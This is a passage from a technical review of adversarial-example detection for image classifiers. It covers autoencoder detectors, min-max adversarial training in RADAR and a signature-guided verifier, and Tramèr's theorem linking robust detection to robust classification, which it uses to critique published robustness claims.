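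The attacker wants a generated image to pass as real and has access to the autoencoder, which is often public. Demchenko and colleagues changed only the generated images, under an $L_\infty$ limit, and measured how well three detectors still separated them from photographs. They used 100 photographs and 300 images from three generators. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation of 3/255 or 4/255. The same altered images worked against all three detectors, and images altered to fool a detector with one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another. Compressing or blurring the images did not restore detection.

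These perturbation sizes do not apply to detectors of adversarial examples. The attacker in this task only has to raise the error, and almost anything that the autoencoder cannot rebuild will do that. An attacker facing MagNet has to keep the error low and fool a classifier with the same change, which is probably harder. But the result confirms that small changes to the input can greatly change reconstruction error, even when the autoencoder was never trained on attacks and there is no trained detector to exploit.

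Reversing the rule would not help, since unaltered generated images would then pass, but adding a second score that moves the other way might. One of the three detectors can also measure how well the generator's diffusion network reconstructs the latent code. This score performed near chance on unaltered images but improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the images away from what the generator had learned. Including it made one version of the attack much weaker and the other slightly weaker. However, the test used 100 generated images, and neither version of the attack was designed to control the second score.

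### The min-max objective

If adaptive attacks find inputs that the detector misses, the defender can find them first and train on them. Let $p_\phi(x)$ be the probability that a detector with weights $\phi$ assigns to $x$ being an attack, and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, with 0 for clean and 1 for attacked. A general form of the objective is

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(p_\phi(x),\, 0\big) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; f(x+\delta) \neq y} \ell\big(p_\phi(x+\delta),\, 1\big)\Big].$$

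The inner step looks for a change to the image that fools the classifier and that the current detector does not flag. The outer step adjusts the detector to flag the changed image, while the first term keeps it from flagging clean images. The two steps then repeat with the updated detector. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers the same way.

Suppose the detector gives a PGD image a 0.95 probability of being adversarial. The loss is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$, so training on that image changes almost nothing. The inner step finds another change within the same limit that still fools the classifier but gets a probability of only 0.10. Its loss is $-\log 0.10 \approx 2.30$, so the outer step makes a large correction to the detector, which training on any number of ready-made PGD images would never have produced.

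The method can only be as good as its inner search. If the search stops finding evasive inputs, either few are left or the detector has become hard to search, and the training loss looks the same in both cases. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST classifier, for example, became hard to search because it learned to mask its gradients.

### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built a detection system on this idea, also known as Generative Adversarial Training. It has a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. When the protected classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector decides whether the image is a genuine dog. Each detector minimises

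$$\mathbb{E}_{x:\, y \neq k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x:\, y = k}\Big[\ell\big(h_k(x),\, 1\big)\Big],$$

where 1 now stands for a genuine member of the class. The dog detector thus trains on clean dogs and on cats, ships and other images that the inner step has altered to look like dogs to it. The training is "asymmetrical" because it leaves the dogs unaltered. Like DRR, the system checks whether an image matches its predicted label, but its mismatched examples contain a real perturbation.

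The inner step does not use the protected classifier. Strictly, it should search only over changes that make the classifier output "dog", but Yin and colleagues drop this condition. Dropping it can only raise the maximum, since the detector then trains against a larger set of inputs that includes all the real attacks. The detectors therefore do not depend on a particular classifier.

Their best models raised the average $L_2$ distance that an attack needed from 3.68 to 5.65 on MNIST, and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. These gains of 54% and 36% are over the best earlier method, so they do not isolate the effect of min-max training. The distances are also upper estimates, because a better attack might succeed at a smaller distance. Yin and colleagues designed their own attack on the combined system because attacks using a loss function adapted from Carlini and Wagner's study tended to get stuck.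 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later re-examined the system.

Training was sensitive to the details of the inner step. The step size that Mądry and colleagues had used to make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust did not do the same for these detectors.

The detectors can also replace the classifier, so a set of robust single-class detectors is nearly a robust classifier. The system gives an image the label of the detector that scores it highest, and rejects the image if even that score is low.

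### RADAR, before and after

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, compare the same detectors before and after adversarial fine-tuning. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains an ordinary image network to label inputs as clean or attacked. They first train this detector on PGD images, then fine-tune it on attacks generated during training against the classifier and the detector together. In the tests, the attacker knows both networks completely and may change each colour value by up to 16/255.

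The table gives averages over six detectors. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and passes the detector at a false-positive rate of 5%. OPGD and SPGD are versions of PGD that optimize for both goals, and only OPGD was used in the fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD on the classifier only | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |
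| CIFAR-10 | OPGD | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SPGD | 0.12 | 0.98 | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | PGD on the classifier only | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| SVHN | OPGD | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | SPGD | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

The "before" columns show most clearly that success against a fixed attack proves little. On SVHN, detectors that perfectly separated PGD images from clean ones scored nearly every adaptive example as less suspicious than a clean image.

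The "after" columns are harder to believe. OPGD and SPGD are closely related, so SPGD is barely an unseen attack. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss levelled off after a few steps against the fine-tuned detectors. They read this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also level off if the attack's search had got stuck.

The longer journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) contains stronger evidence that the search was poor. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the perturbation limit rose, with success rates between 0% and 17% on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. A thorough search could not produce this pattern, because any perturbation allowed at a limit of 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as the highest rate at any smaller limit.

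The journal version also compares RADAR with ContraNet, the network from *MixDefense* that reconstructs an image under its predicted label. Against the two adaptive attacks, RADAR kept nearly 100% accuracy at limits of 0.01 and 8/255. ContraNet did well at 0.01 but lost accuracy at 8/255.

Lapid and colleagues say that their approach involves no trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier never changes. The classifier's own accuracy does stay the same, but a system that rejects 5% of clean images gives fewer correct answers. They also acknowledge that the detectors may not withstand attacks measured in other norms, such as $L_1$ and $L_2$.

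### What an autoencoder would need

An autoencoder's detection score usually has gradients, so the same training could in principle apply to it. With $A$ for the autoencoder and $p_A(x)$ for its score converted to a probability, the objective would be

$$\min_A\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\|x - A(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\Big(\ell\big(p_A(x), 0\big) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; f(x+\delta) \neq y} \ell\big(p_A(x+\delta), 1\big)\Big)\Big].$$

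This replaces the fixed list of attack families in a separation term with a search against the current autoencoder.

For a score based on pixel error, $s_A(x) = \|x - A(x)\|_2$, the difficulty is geometric. If $L$ is the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant, then

$$|s_A(x+\delta) - s_A(x)| \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + \|A(x+\delta) - A(x)\|_2 \;\le\; (1 + L)\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Suppose the threshold requires an attacked image to score 5 more than its clean original. If the perturbation changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, its $L_2$ size is 1.74, so $L$ must be at least $5/1.74 - 1 \approx 1.9$. For a CW perturbation of size 0.30, about the average that fooled an undefended classifier in the MagNet re-evaluation, $L$ must be at least 15.7. The autoencoder would have to change its output sharply in response to changes that nobody can see, and still reproduce clean images accurately.

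A score that compares the classifier's predictions on the image and its reconstruction avoids this difficulty. Training must then ensure that whenever the classifier mislabels an attacked image, it labels the reconstruction differently. The correct label is the most useful alternative, and AdvAE already trains for it with an inner attack on the autoencoder and classifier together.

AdvAE's accuracy figures give a rough idea of how well a detector would work if it compared the classifier's labels for an input and its reconstruction. Under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, 43.6% of the reconstructions kept the right label. If PGD came close to the worst case, any allowed change that fooled the classifier on those images would also make the two labels disagree, so the detector would protect at least 43.6% of images. But it would also flag at least a quarter of clean images, which few operators could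 accept. A detection loss would have to reduce these false alarms, which AdvAE's training addresses only indirectly.

The inner step must also attack the full system as deployed. If MagNet runs with both its detectors and its reformer, the search must evade every detection score and produce a wrong label after reconstruction. With a prediction-based score, each search step runs the classifier twice and the autoencoder once. RADAR used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because of the computation required.

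It is unclear whether anyone has trained an autoencoder's detection score in this way. AdvAE uses a min-max objective, but it rewards correct labels rather than detection. The detectors trained in RADAR and by Yin and colleagues are not autoencoders.

### The signature-guided verifier

*Learning to Verify* (2026) applies min-max training to a verifier, a second network that checks the protected classifier, and its results are far more modest than RADAR's. The detection score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far start the verifier as a copy of the classifier and train it to recover the correct label from attacked images. The attacks made in the inner step of training fool both networks and also imitate the target class's "signature", the pattern of activations typical of real images of that class.

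The tests used 1,000 successful targeted attacks for each setting, repeated with three random seeds. The attacker knew both networks. The bypass rate is the share of these attacks that the detector accepted.

| Dataset | Attack | AUROC | Detected at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.808 | 41.7% | 56.9% |
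| STL-10 | PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.799 | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, $L_2$, 3.0 | 0.645 | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | CW, $L_2$, 3.0 | 0.715 | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | CW, $L_2$, 3.0 | 0.879 | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The detection and bypass rates do not quite add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

The verifier catches about four in ten attacks under the training measure. This is poor for a security system but much better than the alternatives. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four simpler scores, including the classifier's own confidence and the distance of its features from the class average. On CIFAR-10, all four had an AUROC of 0.03 or less, and at least 98% of attacks got through. Auto-PGD, which was not used in training, gave almost the same results as PGD on every dataset.

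The $L_2$ attack nearly always evaded the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.715, but at a 5% false-positive rate the verifier caught only half as many attacks as flagging 5% of images at random would have. On STL-10 the verifier did better against CW than against PGD. Image size may explain this. Changing every pixel value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ change of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allowed much larger changes than the training did. On STL-10's 96 × 96 images, the same change has an $L_2$ size of 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 was tighter than the one used in training.

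Detection improved when Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the signatures from the inner step and kept everything else the same. In a paired comparison, the AUROC against adaptive PGD rose from 0.791 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.805 to 0.855 on SVHN. The bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. A plausible reason is that the inner step can make only a limited perturbation. If it uses part of that perturbation to imitate the target class's activations, it produces weaker attacks on the verifier, which then learns less from them. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

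Removing the adaptive training had a much larger effect. In a CIFAR-10 test, AUROC dropped from 0.817 to 0.010 and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The min-max step accounts for nearly all of the verifier's resistance to adaptive attacks.

### Tramèr's reduction

RADAR reports an AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 16/255, while the verifier reaches 0.79 at 8/255. To judge which claim is more plausible, we can use a result from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that a detector robust at distance $d$ can be turned into a classifier equally robust at distance $d/2$, although the classifier may take too long to run in practice.

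"Detector" here means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within distance $d$. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure because otherwise a system that rejected everything would be perfectly robust.

The new classifier works as follows on an input $\hat{x}$:

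1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, it returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches all inputs within distance $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

Suppose that an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $d/2$ to get $\hat{x}$, and that the detector is robust on $x$. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

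$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x'\| \le \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2} = d.$$

The detector is robust out to distance $d$, so the classifier correctly labels any input the detector accepts within that distance, including $\hat{x}$.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But it can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

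Conversely, given a classifier robust at $d/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $d/2$. To go undetected, an attack at distance $d$ would need the same wrong label everywhere within $d/2$ of it, including at the midpoint between it and the clean image. But the robust classifier labels that midpoint correctly. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, which lowers clean accuracy.

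The theorem can expose weak claims. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79%. He checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers reported such a breakthrough, and later tests had already broken many of the detectors.

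Tramèr argues that the absence of the implied classifier is still evidence, even if the classifier would be too slow to build, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers robust. The evidence suggests that classifiers lack training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did.

The same check can be applied to RADAR's VGG-13 classifier for CIFAR-10, which labels 94.2% of clean images correctly. With 5% false positives and no successful attacks, the system would be robust on at least 89% of images at 16/255. That would imply a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, ten points above the 2021 record at only 4/255. Classifiers may have improved since 2021, but this result, together with attack success rates that fell as the perturbation limit rose, suggests that the attacks in the RADAR tests were too weak. The journal version of RADAR does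 not cite Tramèr's theorem.

The verifier passes the same check easily. More than half of the attacks bypassed it at 8/255, and nearly every attack had fooled the classifier, so the system was robust on at most about 45% of CIFAR-10 images. This implies a classifier that is at most about 45% accurate at 4/255, well below what researchers had achieved by 2021.

The theorem also implies that if no classifier for a task can withstand changes of size $\epsilon$, no detector can withstand changes of size $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's text gives $\epsilon/2$, which appears to be a slip, since his theorem yields $2\epsilon$.) The conflict that he and Boneh found between robustness to different types of perturbation therefore applies to detectors too, at twice the perturbation size.

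None of this makes robust detection impossible. A detector as good as the best classifiers would handle perturbations twice as large. It might also be fast even if the matching classifier is slow, and proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not rule out an efficient detector.

The theorem also does not apply to a detection rate against a fixed attack. MagNet could catch nearly every CW example from an attacker unaware of it, and this would imply nothing about classifiers, because the proof needs a guarantee for every input within distance $d$. A detector with many false positives implies only a weak classifier, since each rejected clean image counts as a failure. The proof also assumes that an attacker can try any input without consequence, so it does not cover a system that locks an attacker out after the first alarm.
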